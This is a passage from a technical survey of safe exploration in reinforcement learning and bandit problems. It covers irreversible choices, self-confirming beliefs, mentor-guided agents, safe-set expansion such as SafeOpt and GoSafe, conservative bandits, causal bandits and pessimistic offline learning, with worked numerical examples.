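In the simplest version of the conflict, one action leads to high reward forever, the only other action leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the Heaven or Hell problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Trying either action once reveals the answer, but the agent can't undo the choice.

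Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe a version in which one action has unlimited positive reward and the other unlimited negative reward. To see why no learner can do better than guess, suppose a coin flip decides which of two buttons gives a reward of M and which gives −M. Any rule for choosing the first button picks the wrong one half the time, and a wrong choice leaves the agent 2M short of the best result. The expected shortfall is therefore M under any rule, and M can be arbitrarily large.

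Adding a third button that does nothing wouldn't reduce this figure. An agent that presses it falls M short of the best result every time, and the guesser falls M short on average. Researchers call this shortfall regret, and most theorems about learning give limits on it. In this case, expected regret is the same for an agent that risks ruin and one that always presses the button that does nothing.

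### What an agent loses by stopping early

One of the researchers behind the "try everything" theorem recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing something enormous. For less extreme experiments, researchers can calculate how much an agent stands to lose by not testing.

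Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. An untried action succeeds 60% of the time, giving a reward of 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, so it is better on average. The agent keeps trying it, but switches permanently to the safe action as soon as failures outnumber successes.

Let r be the probability that failures ever get one ahead. The first try fails with probability 0.4, and then the agent quits at once. Otherwise successes are one ahead, and failures have to gain one and then gain one again, which has probability r². So

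r = 0.4 + 0.6r²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and the right one is 2/3 because successes outnumber failures on average. An agent with this rule abandons the better action two times out of three. If it waits until failures lead by five, failures must make a net gain of one five times, so the probability falls to (2/3)⁵, or about 13%.

Waiting costs something if the untried action is really the worse one. The table also gives the average loss, compared with always choosing the better action, for an untried action that succeeds only 40% of the time:

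| Lead of failures at which the agent quits | Chance of abandoning the 60% action | Average loss over 1,000 choices, 60% action | Average loss over 1,000 choices, 40% action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 66 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 13% | 13 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 1.6 | 5 |

This example shows the asymmetry between false levers and missed ones. An agent that wrongly thinks the 40% action is good is certain to stop taking it eventually, but an agent that has given up on the 60% action never returns to it.

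Waiting longer before quitting seems to do little harm here because failures do no lasting damage. If one in a hundred failures of the 40% action destroyed the agent, quitting at a lead of one would carry about a 3% risk of destruction, and waiting for a lead of five would raise that to about 13%. Waiting longer makes the agent less likely to abandon a good action but more likely to be destroyed by a deadly one, and it has to choose its rule before it knows which kind it is facing.

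### Beliefs that protect themselves

These quitting rules are crude, and a better agent would weigh what it might learn from another try against what it might lose. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed that this doesn't remove the problem. A shop has to choose between two prices without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each. If the shop values present profit above future profit, it may settle on the worse price and never find out, even when it follows the best possible policy. Economists call this incomplete learning. Testing the rejected price again costs money now, and once the shop is confident enough, the expected benefit no longer covers the cost.

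Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or never gives anything. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward and 1/4 to it doing so from the start. Each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. Trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for ignoring it, so the agent should explore. But if it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent should never try again. If the action would have started giving rewards at step 200, the agent misses them all, despite having reasoned correctly. The "try everything" theorem doesn't apply to this agent, because it is willing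 to stop exploring.

Such an agent settles into what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines this as a situation in which each player responds as well as possible to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens in play. Beliefs about what would follow from actions that nobody takes may be wrong, and repeating the game never exposes the errors.

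*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives two examples that show both halves of the asymmetry. In the first, a ruler takes one unit of a peasant's four-unit harvest in peacetime and all four in wartime. War is as likely as peace, and the peasant decides whether to plant before knowing which it will be. An adviser sees in the accounts that high taxes go with high revenue and recommends high taxes every year. The peasant then eats the seed corn instead of planting it. Revenue falls to zero, and the ruler soon discovers that the adviser mistook a correlation for a causal effect.

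In the second example, an international agency advises two countries on whether to grant monopolies to a foreign investor. Each unit of investment is worth three in total under a monopoly and four under competition. Occasionally one of the countries, but never both, refuses to grant a monopoly, and the investor moves all the money to the other. The agency's records therefore show zero benefit without a monopoly and an average of a little over three with a monopoly, so it recommends monopolies everywhere. If both countries refused, the investor would stay and each would do better. The records are accurate and support correct predictions about one country acting alone, but they contain no case of both refusing at once, and the small experiments strengthen the wrong conclusion. A rule that permits only small departures from normal practice can mislead any agent in this way.

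Fudenberg and Levine explain that players who care enough about the future will try actions they don't normally take, and so learn what follows from a single departure. But even very patient players can keep false beliefs about what happens after two departures in a row, because the situations that would test those beliefs hardly ever arise. Impatient players can keep a self-confirming mistake indefinitely. People in laboratory experiments also make self-confirming mistakes.

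### A mentor who explores instead

The two-action case is hopeless without further assumptions, and Plaut and colleagues sort the usual ones into three groups. The most common is that the agent can recover from every error, because the environment resets or because every state can be reached from every other. Another is that the agent has prior knowledge of what is dangerous, and the least common is that it gets outside help. Parents provide some of each, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that artificial agents may need a theory of "parenting" too. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that a mistake may break an arm but not a neck, until the child knows enough to judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

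The paper's own proposal, Mentee, never explores by itself. It lets a mentor choose the action when it expects to learn enough from watching, and otherwise takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs. The paper proves that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid with walls, dispensers that give a reward three times out of four, and traps that give a penalty of 30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than both its mentor and three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. It asked for help in about 7% of steps.

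Mentee's actions can still destroy it, because only its exploration is safe. Cohen and colleagues point out that it might generalise badly and fall into a trap while pursuing reward.

### Respecting precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) deals with that danger by making the agent pessimistic as well. The agent assigns a probability to each possible model of the world in its list. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β, such as 95%. It then looks for the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. It asks the mentor to choose if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every plan has a worst case of zero.

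Pick any event that has never happened, such as the release of a certain gas. Cohen and Hutter prove that an agent with β close enough to 1 will probably never be the first to cause it, over its whole lifetime. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. In symbols, the probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c·w)

where w is the probability that the agent gives the true model at the start. The number c compares this with the starting probability of a twin model, which is identical to the true one until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards.

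The proof is nearly a mirror image of the one about the red switch, with an imaginary hell holding the agent back instead of an imaginary heaven forcing it to act. Until the event happens, no observation can distinguish the true model from its twin, so their relative probabilities don't change. If β is high enough, the twin stays on the agent's list, and any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

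This caution rests on a self-confirming belief that the designers want the agent to have. Only the forbidden event could refute the twin, and the agent avoids the event because of the twin. The theorem also applies to harmless or useful events, so an agent that never releases the gas may also never give a new medicine that would have worked. If the mentor causes the event first, it is no longer unprecedented, and the agent can learn from what follows.

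The agent can learn about causes within the range of what its mentor does. In one example, a mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. The mentor's coin flips work as a randomized experiment, and the agent uses the result.

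The theorem applies only if the mentor's choices depend on nothing but chance and the history that the agent can also see. A machine operator who opens the valve after hearing that the engine is running well breaks this assumption if the agent can't hear the engine. The confounding described earlier can then return.

The required level of pessimism can also be extreme. If the true model starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and its twin is a tenth as likely, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 99.9999%. A long period in which only the mentor acts could raise the true model's probability and lower the required β. The calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models, and the results on performance don't limit how long the agent may take to reach it.

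### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues prove a guarantee with explicit rates by assuming that the agent can measure how similar two situations are. They also use a stricter standard of success. The agent and mentor start from the same place and run separately, and the agent's regret is the difference between their total rewards. An agent in a pit no longer counts as successful if the mentor would have stayed out of it.

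At each step, the algorithm predicts what the mentor would do. It then checks whether it has asked for help in a sufficiently similar situation and seen the mentor take that action. If so, it usually takes the action. Otherwise, it asks and copies the answer. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. The key assumption is that an action the mentor takes in one situation is almost as good as the mentor's own choice in a similar one, with a loss at most proportional to the distance between the situations. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the algorithm would need a measure of similarity under which the two are far apart.

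They prove that both the regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question go to zero as the number of steps T grows. In the earlier *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help (2024)*, the agent only had to avoid disaster. Both quantities fall slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the number of questions grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, a million steps require about 32,000 questions when n is 1, and more than half a million when n is 10.

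This agent doesn't learn which actions cause which outcomes. It never observes rewards, and its only feedback is what the mentor does. If the mentor always opens a valve that has no effect, the agent will always open it too, and nothing in its experience could correct this.

Plaut and colleagues describe a result by Kosoy (2019) for environments with finitely many states. If the mentor takes only safe actions but has some chance of taking the best one, the agent can reach the best possible reward and surpass the mentor. By varying its behaviour within safe limits, the mentor provides experiments that the agent can't safely run for itself.

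### Abstaining without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut ask what an agent can do when nobody is available to help. At each step it sees a new case and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The agent knows that this reward is positive in the most familiar kind of case and changes by at most L for each unit of distance from there. The cases are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

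Two negative results limit what is possible. First, if the distribution has such a long tail that the average distance is infinite, an agent that commits to the first case regardless of its distance can have infinite expected regret. Second, the Heaven or Hell problem returns when every case lies at a distance T, equal to the number of steps, and the reward for committing is either always 1 or always 1 − LT. If the reward is 1 − LT, a single commitment adds LT − 1 to the agent's regret. If the reward is 1, never committing leads to a regret of T. Regret grows in proportion to T either way, so the agent can't learn to do well.

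When most cases are closer than that, the algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar cases, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of T, and divides it into small cells. It always abstains outside the region. In each cell, it commits until even an optimistic estimate of the cell's average reward is negative, then abstains there for good. For a million steps, the radius is about 14, so a single mistake loses at most a little over 14L in reward.

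Within the region, this rule largely keeps the agent from stopping too early. With probability at least 1 − 1/T, the agent never gives up on a cell that contains any case where committing would have a positive payoff. It also learns a causal effect from its own experiments, because it decides whether to commit using only the case it sees and compares the result with a known payoff of zero. It learns nothing about cases outside the region, including whether committing there would have a positive payoff.

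The method needs a safe way to do nothing, which a surgeon halfway through an operation or a car on a motorway doesn't have. The agent must also know L. If it underestimates L, it allows too little for differences between cases in the same cell, so it may give up on a cell where committing would sometimes be beneficial. As Liaw and Plaut acknowledge, their model treats an error as irreparable only relative to a fixed number of steps. A loss of a million is ruinous over a million steps but minor over a trillion, whereas a destroyed robot stays destroyed however long the other robots run.

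## Algorithms that experiment within safety limits

The trusted region in Liaw and Plaut's algorithm has a fixed radius, and the agent learns nothing outside it. An agent can go further if each safe experiment also helps it judge which other experiments are safe. For example, a doctor who has seen a patient tolerate one dose may be willing to try a slightly higher one. Because agents of this kind set the variables themselves, they measure causal effects directly instead of inferring them from somebody else's records, as long as nothing hidden influences both their choices and the outcome.

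### Safe-set expansion, step by step

The safe set is the set of actions that the agent can currently show to be safe with high probability. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that starts with a small safe set and enlarges it. SafeOpt looks for the action with the highest average reward, but it tests only actions whose average reward it can show to be at least a threshold h.

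The algorithm needs at least one setting that is known to be safe, since otherwise its first test would be a gamble. It also needs a limit L on how much the reward can change per unit of distance between settings. It models the unknown rewards with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings have similar rewards. For every setting, the model gives an estimate and a margin of error, which is small near settings the agent has tested and large far from them. Each round then has five steps:

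1. Use the results so far to calculate a lower and an upper limit for the reward at each setting.
2. Add a new setting to the safe set if some setting already in the set has a lower limit of at least h plus L times the distance between the two.
3. Within the safe set, mark every setting that might be the best one, and every setting near the edge that could enlarge the set if its result were good.
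4. Test the marked setting with the widest gap between its limits.
5. Update the model and return to step 1.

Suppose a dial runs from 0 to 12, output must average at least 50, and each unit on the dial changes output by at most 10. Setting 3 is known to be safe. Three tests might go like this:

| Setting tested | Lower limit on output | Safe set after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 1 to 5 |
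| 5 | 65 | 1 to 6.5 |
| 6.5 | 52 | 1 to 6.7 |

The first test result is 20 points above the threshold, so the algorithm can move up to two units in either direction. The steps get shorter as output approaches the threshold. The guarantee fails if L is too low. If output can really change by 20 per unit, setting 5 might produce only 30, even though the algorithm certified it as safe.

Step 3 matters because settings at the edge often have low rewards, and an agent that only follows reward has no reason to test them. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tests the certified setting with the highest upper limit. SafeOpt came closer to the best result on average across 100 simulated functions, with 100 starting points each. The simpler rule sometimes left the edge untested and got stuck at a local optimum.

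The tests of SafeOpt also used film ratings and measurements of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries, where the task was to choose patterns of electrical stimulation. In both cases, an algorithm without a safety limit soon chose an option below the threshold, while SafeOpt rarely did. However, the threshold applies to the average result at a setting, so a setting that meets it can still burst a pipe in one run out of a hundred.

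Robots often need several safety limits that are separate from performance. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) give the example of an aggressive controller that might follow a path accurately on average but demand more than the motors can deliver. Their version of SafeOpt models each limit separately and tests a setting only if it satisfies all of them. They used it to tune the controller of a real quadrotor drone, and applied what it had learned at one flying speed to other speeds.

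### Safe settings beyond a gap

Suppose that output on the dial falls below 50 between settings 7 and 8, then climbs to 85 at setting 12. The best setting on the near side gives 75. SafeOpt will find that setting but never learn about setting 12, however many tests it runs on the near side, because every path to setting 12 passes through unsafe settings. Sui and colleagues therefore guarantee only the best setting reachable from the start, and point out that no algorithm with the same information could safely guarantee more.

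A safe gap can also stop the agent. If the agent can measure output only to within 1 point, it can't get past a stretch where output is 50.5. Either way, no permitted experiment can reveal the lever.

*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) avoids the problem by requiring a larger set of settings that are known to be safe at the outset. Another remedy is to start a risky test and stop it in time. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, do this with robots, whose failures usually take time to develop. Their algorithm first learns the positions and speeds from which a backup controller can rescue the robot. It then tries settings from across the whole range, including ones it can't certify as safe, and switches to the backup as soon as the robot comes close to a state from which it might not recover.

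In an experiment on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm has to keep balanced, GoSafe ran 20 ordinary SafeOpt tests and then spent 100 tests learning where the backup works. Next, it searched globally. It had to interrupt most of the tests in this search, but it eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. A method that tolerates failures found an equally good controller in far fewer tests. It took 28 tests with 10 failures in one run, and 18 tests with 7 failures in another.

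The approach works only if the agent can monitor the system continuously and the danger builds up slowly enough for the backup to intervene. A doctor, for example, can't withdraw a drug the patient has already absorbed. Even for a robot, GoSafe is guaranteed to find the best setting only if the robot, under that setting, stays in states from which the backup can rescue it.

Keeping an explicit list of safe settings also becomes impractical when a policy has thousands of parameters. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) learns a model of how the environment responds and uses it to define the safe set. A policy counts as safe if it is close enough to a policy already in the set, judged by the highest cost that any plausible model predicts. For a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores reward and runs the safe policy whose results it can predict least well. It then tries to maximize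 reward. The proof covers an idealized version of the algorithm. The practical version, which can learn from camera images, had significantly fewer violations than its competitors on standard simulated tasks. The paper contrasts this approach with a shield, which replaces unsafe actions but doesn't direct the agent towards informative ones, so exploration can be arbitrarily poor.

### A floor under total reward

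A business may be able to afford some bad trials as long as its overall income holds up. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional web company that suspects its home page could earn more but can't afford to fall more than 10% behind its current revenue at any time. A conservative bandit algorithm looks for the best option by trial, but after every round t it must satisfy

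total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t

where μ₀ is the average reward of the default option and α is the permitted shortfall, here 0.1.

The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the budget for experiments. If the default earns 0.5 per round, the floor rises by 0.45 per round, so each round with the default adds 0.05 to the budget. Trying a new option that might earn nothing can reduce the budget by 0.45. The company therefore has to use the default nine times before its first trial. Once it can show that the new option earns at least 0.45, further trials no longer reduce the budget.

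Each round, Wu and colleagues' algorithm picks the option that could plausibly be the best, then calculates a low estimate of what the budget would be after trying it. If that estimate is negative, the algorithm uses the default instead.

Wu and colleagues compare this with a simpler plan, which uses the default until the budget covers every loss a standard algorithm might make, and then runs that algorithm without restriction. The simpler plan multiplies the worst-case regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in this example. With the better algorithm, the floor only adds a term to the regret, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this. They also prove that enforcing the floor only at the end would not improve the worst case. *Conservative Contextual Combinatorial Cascading Bandit* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a more complicated problem: the floor reduces reward in only a finite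 number of rounds, but a stricter floor causes a larger loss.

A safety floor restricts exploration less when the agent can use earnings from earlier rounds to offset a low one. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) instead applies the floor to each round separately. Under that rule, the company in the example could never try an option that might earn less than 0.45, however much it had earned before. It would have to learn about that option from similar ones that are already safe to use.

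The company also can't learn everything it needs from years of experience with the default. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) notes that it is possible to know exactly what a baseline policy earns and still know little about why, because its data may cover only some combinations of features. If the home page always shows a large picture next to a discount, the company can estimate precisely what the two earn together, but it can't tell whether the picture raises earnings or is correlated with them only because it always appears with the discount. To find out, the company has to spend some of its budget on showing one without the other.

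### When safety costs little

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) suggests that an agent can explore safely with almost no extra data. In reward-free learning, the agent first explores without any reward, and must learn enough about its environment to find a good policy for whatever reward it receives later. This is a demanding test for a safety rule because the agent needs data about every action that might later be useful.

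The agent starts from a baseline policy known to be safe and mixes in a few random actions. It makes only these small departures until its model of the environment is accurate enough. It then considers every policy that it estimates would stay within the safety limit, after allowing for errors in the model and for the random actions. It runs the policy with the most uncertain estimates, and repeats this until the estimates for all permitted policies are reasonably certain. For two standard kinds of environment, the number of episodes needed matches or beats the best earlier results for unrestricted learners, up to constant factors.

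The agent can take the random actions safely because the theorem measures safety by expected cost. Suppose the worst possible episode has a cost of 1, the limit on expected cost is 0.10, and the baseline's expected cost is 0.06. If the agent acts at random with probability 2% at a single step, the expected cost rises by at most 0.02, to 0.08, even if the random action is the worst available. The agent can therefore try every action occasionally and stay within the limit.

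But if a cost of 1 means a destroyed robot, a limit of 0.10 allows the policy to destroy the robot in one episode out of ten. The guarantee of "zero constraint violation" means that, with high probability, no policy's average cost exceeds the limit, so accidents can still happen. The theorem also assumes that each episode starts afresh, so it doesn't cover an agent that can't restart after a fatal accident.

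Huang and colleagues also assume that the agent knows how far below the limit its baseline is, that it knows the cost of each action in each situation, and that any limit it may face can be met with some room to spare. The baseline's margin restricts the share of random actions, so a baseline that costs 0.09 would allow at most a quarter as many as one that costs 0.06. In the factory, the second assumption means knowing beforehand that an open valve on an unhealthy machine is dangerous. Safe exploration takes little extra effort under these conditions largely because somebody has already identified the dangers.

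### A small ration of random trials

The example of the factory's valve shows how much a little randomness can achieve. The valve has no effect, but in the records, opening it appears to be worth 36 points. Suppose the owner sets the valve by coin flip in a random 2% of runs and leaves the rest to the operators.

About 30 coin-flip runs in each position are enough to distinguish a true effect of zero from one of 36 points. The standard error of the difference is then about 13 points, so 36 points is nearly three standard errors. A conventional test at the 5% level would detect a real effect of that size more than four times out of five. Sixty random runs at a rate of 2% take 3,000 runs in total. Smaller effects take far longer, because the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the effect:

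| Effect to distinguish from zero | Random runs per position | Total runs if 2% are random |
|---|---|---|
| 36 points | 30 | 3,000 |
| 18 points | 120 | 12,000 |
| 6 points | 1,080 | 108,000 |

A small number of random runs is therefore good for showing that an action with a large apparent effect doesn't cause the outcome, but poor for detecting a small real effect. The analyst also has to know which runs were random, because the open valve will still appear to add about 35 points if the 60 random runs are pooled with the other 2,940.

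In about 15 of the 60 random runs, the coin flip leads to the valve being opened on an unhealthy machine, which risks a burst pipe. The operators would have taken that risk in 6 of those runs. Over all 3,000 runs, the number of risky openings rises from 300 to 309, or 3%. This small increase is worth accepting to get an answer that can't be found from the ordinary records.

Lowering the ration doesn't reduce the number of dangerous openings. At 10%, the owner would have the answer after 600 runs instead of 3,000, with the same 15 dangerous openings. A smaller ration only spreads them over more runs, which gives the owner time to stop the experiment after a first accident. This helps if a burst pipe is expensive but not if it destroys the factory.

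The owner can make the experiment safer by choosing when to randomize. The operators can see the machine's health, even though nobody records it, so they could avoid all dangerous openings by flipping the coin only when the machine is healthy. The experiment would correctly show that the valve has no effect on healthy machines, but it would provide no evidence about unhealthy ones.

### Experiments guided by a causal graph

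If the agent has a causal graph, it can often replace some experiments with observations. A causal bandit is a bandit algorithm that uses a graph in this way. In the budgeted version, an intervention uses more of a fixed budget than an observation does, and the agent has to divide the budget between them.

Suppose ten independent switches may affect output, with no hidden common causes. Nine are on in half of all runs, and the tenth is almost never on. An agent that treats the twenty switch positions as unrelated options and wants 50 trials of each needs 1,000 interventions. An agent that has the causal graph knows that a run in which a switch happened to be on is as informative as one in which somebody turned it on. A hundred observed runs give it about 50 examples of each position for the nine ordinary switches, and only the tenth switch's "on" position needs 50 interventions. If an observation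 costs 1 unit and an intervention costs 10, the total cost falls from 10,000 units to 600. The saving disappears for a switch like the valve, because a hidden cause affects both the valve and the output.

*Constrained Causal Bayesian Optimization* (Aglietti, Malek and colleagues, 2023) deals with continuous settings and limits on side effects. In one of its simulated examples, the goal is to minimize prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker used in screening for prostate cancer, while keeping body mass index below 25. An experiment can set aspirin, statins, calorie intake or any combination of them, which gives seven options. In the causal graph, aspirin and statins don't affect body mass index, and its average in the records is above 25. The three options that leave calorie intake alone must therefore break the limit, so they can be ruled out without an experiment.

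For the remaining four, the algorithm models the effects on the marker and on body mass index together, then chooses experiments that are likely both to improve on the best result so far and to stay within the limit. This is a weaker form of safety than SafeOpt's, because the algorithm may still run an experiment that breaks the limit. With 100 observational records, the version that makes most use of the graph stayed within the limit in every experiment and found the best treatment fastest. With only 10 records, it failed to find the best treatment, and a method that ignores causal structure beat all the causal versions. Aglietti and colleagues explain that the small sample made the algorithm misestimate its own uncertainty, which stopped it from exploring. Chance correlations in a small set of records can therefore prevent the experiments that would correct them.

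Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks*, combine a causal graph with safe-set expansion. Their system is a 5G mobile network on a testbed, with a graph of 220 variables and 367 arrows. The algorithm first calculates from monitoring data which settings are probably safe, so nobody has to supply a safe starting point. It then intervenes within this set of settings, choosing the one with the most uncertainty per unit of cost, and enlarges the set as results come in.

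They report that the method is up to ten times more sample-efficient than methods that don't use the causal structure. On the testbed, they compared it with the same algorithm without its causal starting estimate, and the tenfold gain appeared in one of two tasks. That task was to find how uneven the load on neighbouring cells may become before the network moves a user from one to the other, and the monitoring data covered the full range of this threshold. In the other task, setting processor allocations between 0.3 and 3 cores, the causal estimate made little difference because the data covered only 0.6 to 1.0 cores.

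The safety standard was also fairly loose. A setting counted as safe if it had at least an 80% probability of meeting the network's requirements, and the target was 70% confidence that the algorithm's whole estimated region was safe. That may be reasonable when failure means a slow data connection, but not when the harm is irreversible.

Aglietti and colleagues and Hammar and colleagues both give their algorithms the causal graph, so the algorithms learn how large the effects are, not which arrows exist. An unnecessary arrow does little harm because the agent can discover that its effect is zero, but a missing arrow or common cause is more serious. Hammar and colleagues built their graph from engineering knowledge and checked it against 168 hours of measurements. The independence tests didn't contradict the graph, but other graphs may imply the same independences.

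*Causal Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a survey by Huang, Le and colleagues, compared seven causal methods with a non-causal one on thirteen simulated problems. No method was best on every problem, the non-causal one was competitive on several, and the rankings could change substantially when the researchers gave the algorithms a wrong causal graph. According to the survey, if the graph is right but an effect isn't identifiable, a sound algorithm detects this and starts without an estimate. If the graph is wrong, the algorithm may start with a confident but biased estimate.

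A safety limit can make such a bias permanent. Suppose operators switch on an emergency pump only when a machine is about to fail, and the graph leaves out the machine's condition. The pump will then appear to cause failures. An agent without a safety limit might try the pump anyway and discover that it prevents them. An agent that tests only settings it can show to be safe will keep the pump off because of the spurious correlation.

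## Cautious learning from records alone

An agent that keeps the emergency pump off can still learn from its other actions, but an agent that may not act at all while it learns has only a record of what someone else did. Many offline learning methods have the agent judge that record very cautiously. Whether this caution protects it depends largely on what the people whose actions were recorded could see.

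### When a record is as good as one's own experience

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that an agent's own experience is free of confounding. The agent has access to everything that influenced its choice, so it can compare occasions on which all those influences were the same. Any remaining difference in its actions is chance, as with a coin flip. In symbols, if O contains every direct cause of the action A, then

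P(Y | O = o, A = a) = P(Y | O = o, do(A = a))

and the agent can read the effect of its action directly from its results.

Their example is a team sport such as hockey. A player near the goal is healthy half the time, and so is the goalkeeper. The player shoots only when healthy, and a shot scores only if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper is injured. A coach whose records leave out the players' health finds that half of all close-range shots score. But if the coach orders every player near the goal to shoot, only a quarter of the shots will score, because half the players are injured. If the coach orders only the players who would have held back to shoot, none of the shots will score, because all of those players are injured. Players who know their own health don't face this discrepancy, because when they are healthy and near the goal, half their shots score whether they chose to shoot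 or were told to.

The risk of confounding therefore depends on what the learner can observe, not on whose record it is. In *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, Schulte and Poupart (2025) ask whether the learner could itself carry out the policy that produced the data, which requires seeing everything that the policy used. The Go program AlphaGo first trained on games between human masters, which was safe from confounding because the whole Go board is visible. A program that learns to drive from drone footage is at risk of confounding if the drivers braked in response to tail lights that the footage doesn't show. A hidden influence on the action, such as a coin flip, does no harm if it affects the outcome only through the action.

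A ban on acting thus does more than reduce the variety of an agent's data. It often replaces unconfounded data with confounded data.

The argument assumes that the agent records what it saw. If a robot steers by camera but stores only its wheel speeds, its own log can be as confounded as another agent's. The argument also covers only the variables that the agent sets. A robot that has never touched a warning lamp can't tell from experience whether switching the lamp off would help. The agents in the maze formed their bad habit entirely from their own experience.

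People may also not know why they act. Schulte and Poupart discuss a gambler whose choices depend on how drunk he is. They think a computer program is unlikely to have this problem, because its interface determines what can influence its output. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) treats agents with such biases as a separate problem and has them consider their first inclination before acting. The gambler could note which machine he is drawn to, then flip a coin to decide whether to play it. He would learn how well each machine pays when he is drawn to it.

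### Subtracting for uncertainty

A pessimistic offline learner ranks actions by a lower confidence bound, a value that the true average is unlikely to fall below. For a single decision, the bound is

L(a) = μ̂(a) − U(a)

where μ̂(a) is the average recorded reward for action a, and U(a) is a penalty for uncertainty. A common choice for U(a) is two standard errors, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N(a), where N(a) is the number of times the action appears in the record.

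Jin and colleagues explain why this helps by splitting an agent's loss into parts. Let μ(a) be the true average reward, a* the best action and â the action that the agent chooses. Then

μ(a*) − μ(â) = [μ̂(â) − μ(â)] + [μ(a*) − μ̂(a*)] + [μ̂(a*) − μ̂(â)]

The first bracket is how much the record overrates the chosen action, which the paper calls spurious correlation. The second is how much it underrates the best action, which the paper calls intrinsic uncertainty. The third can't be positive if the agent chooses the action with the highest recorded average.

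Suppose action A has a true success rate of 60%, and the record shows 232 successes in 400 trials, or 58%. Action B has a true success rate of 50% but happened to succeed in 7 of its 10 recorded trials. An agent that trusts the recorded averages picks B and succeeds 10 percentage points less often than it would with A. In the formula, this loss is 20 points for overrating B, plus 2 for underrating A, minus the 12 by which B looks better.

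Most of the loss comes from overestimating the chosen action. Each average is correct in expectation, but an agent that picks the highest one tends to pick an action whose average is too high. Using the lower bound L prevents this if U is large enough to cover the error in every average. L then never exceeds an action's true value, and the agent loses at most 2U(a*). Here L is about 53% for A and 41% for B, so the pessimistic agent picks A.

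In problems with many steps, the algorithm works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty at each step. The loss is then at most twice the sum of the penalties the best policy would incur. The record therefore needs to cover well only what the best policy would do. For one standard class of problems, Jin and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a factor that depends on the size of the problem.

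The method does badly when the rarely tried action is the better one. Even if B succeeds 80% of the time, the pessimistic method still chooses A. It would switch to B only after about 30 trials of B at the recorded success rate, and it isn't allowed to run any. If the record contains no cases of the actions a better policy would take, no method can reliably find that policy without further assumptions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends checking a record's coverage before using it to change a policy, and waiting for more data if the coverage is poor.

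The penalty is also hard to calculate for neural networks. In *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021) train several networks to estimate the value of each action and use the disagreement between the networks as the penalty. Early in training, this disagreement is a poor guide to the real uncertainty, so their algorithm stays close to the recorded actions at first and gradually relaxes that constraint. They illustrate the danger of spurious correlations with a society in which good deeds make a good end more likely but don't guarantee it. A robot that learns from a small sample could take up wrongdoing because a few wrongdoers in it were lucky.

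### More records, more confidence in the wrong valve

The penalty doesn't help with the factory's valve. The table shows what an agent that allows for two standard errors would calculate if the machine's health is missing from the record:

| Records for each position | Lower limit, valve open | Upper limit, valve closed | True rate in either position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 52% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 45% | 60% |
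| 100,000 | 78% | 42% | 60% |

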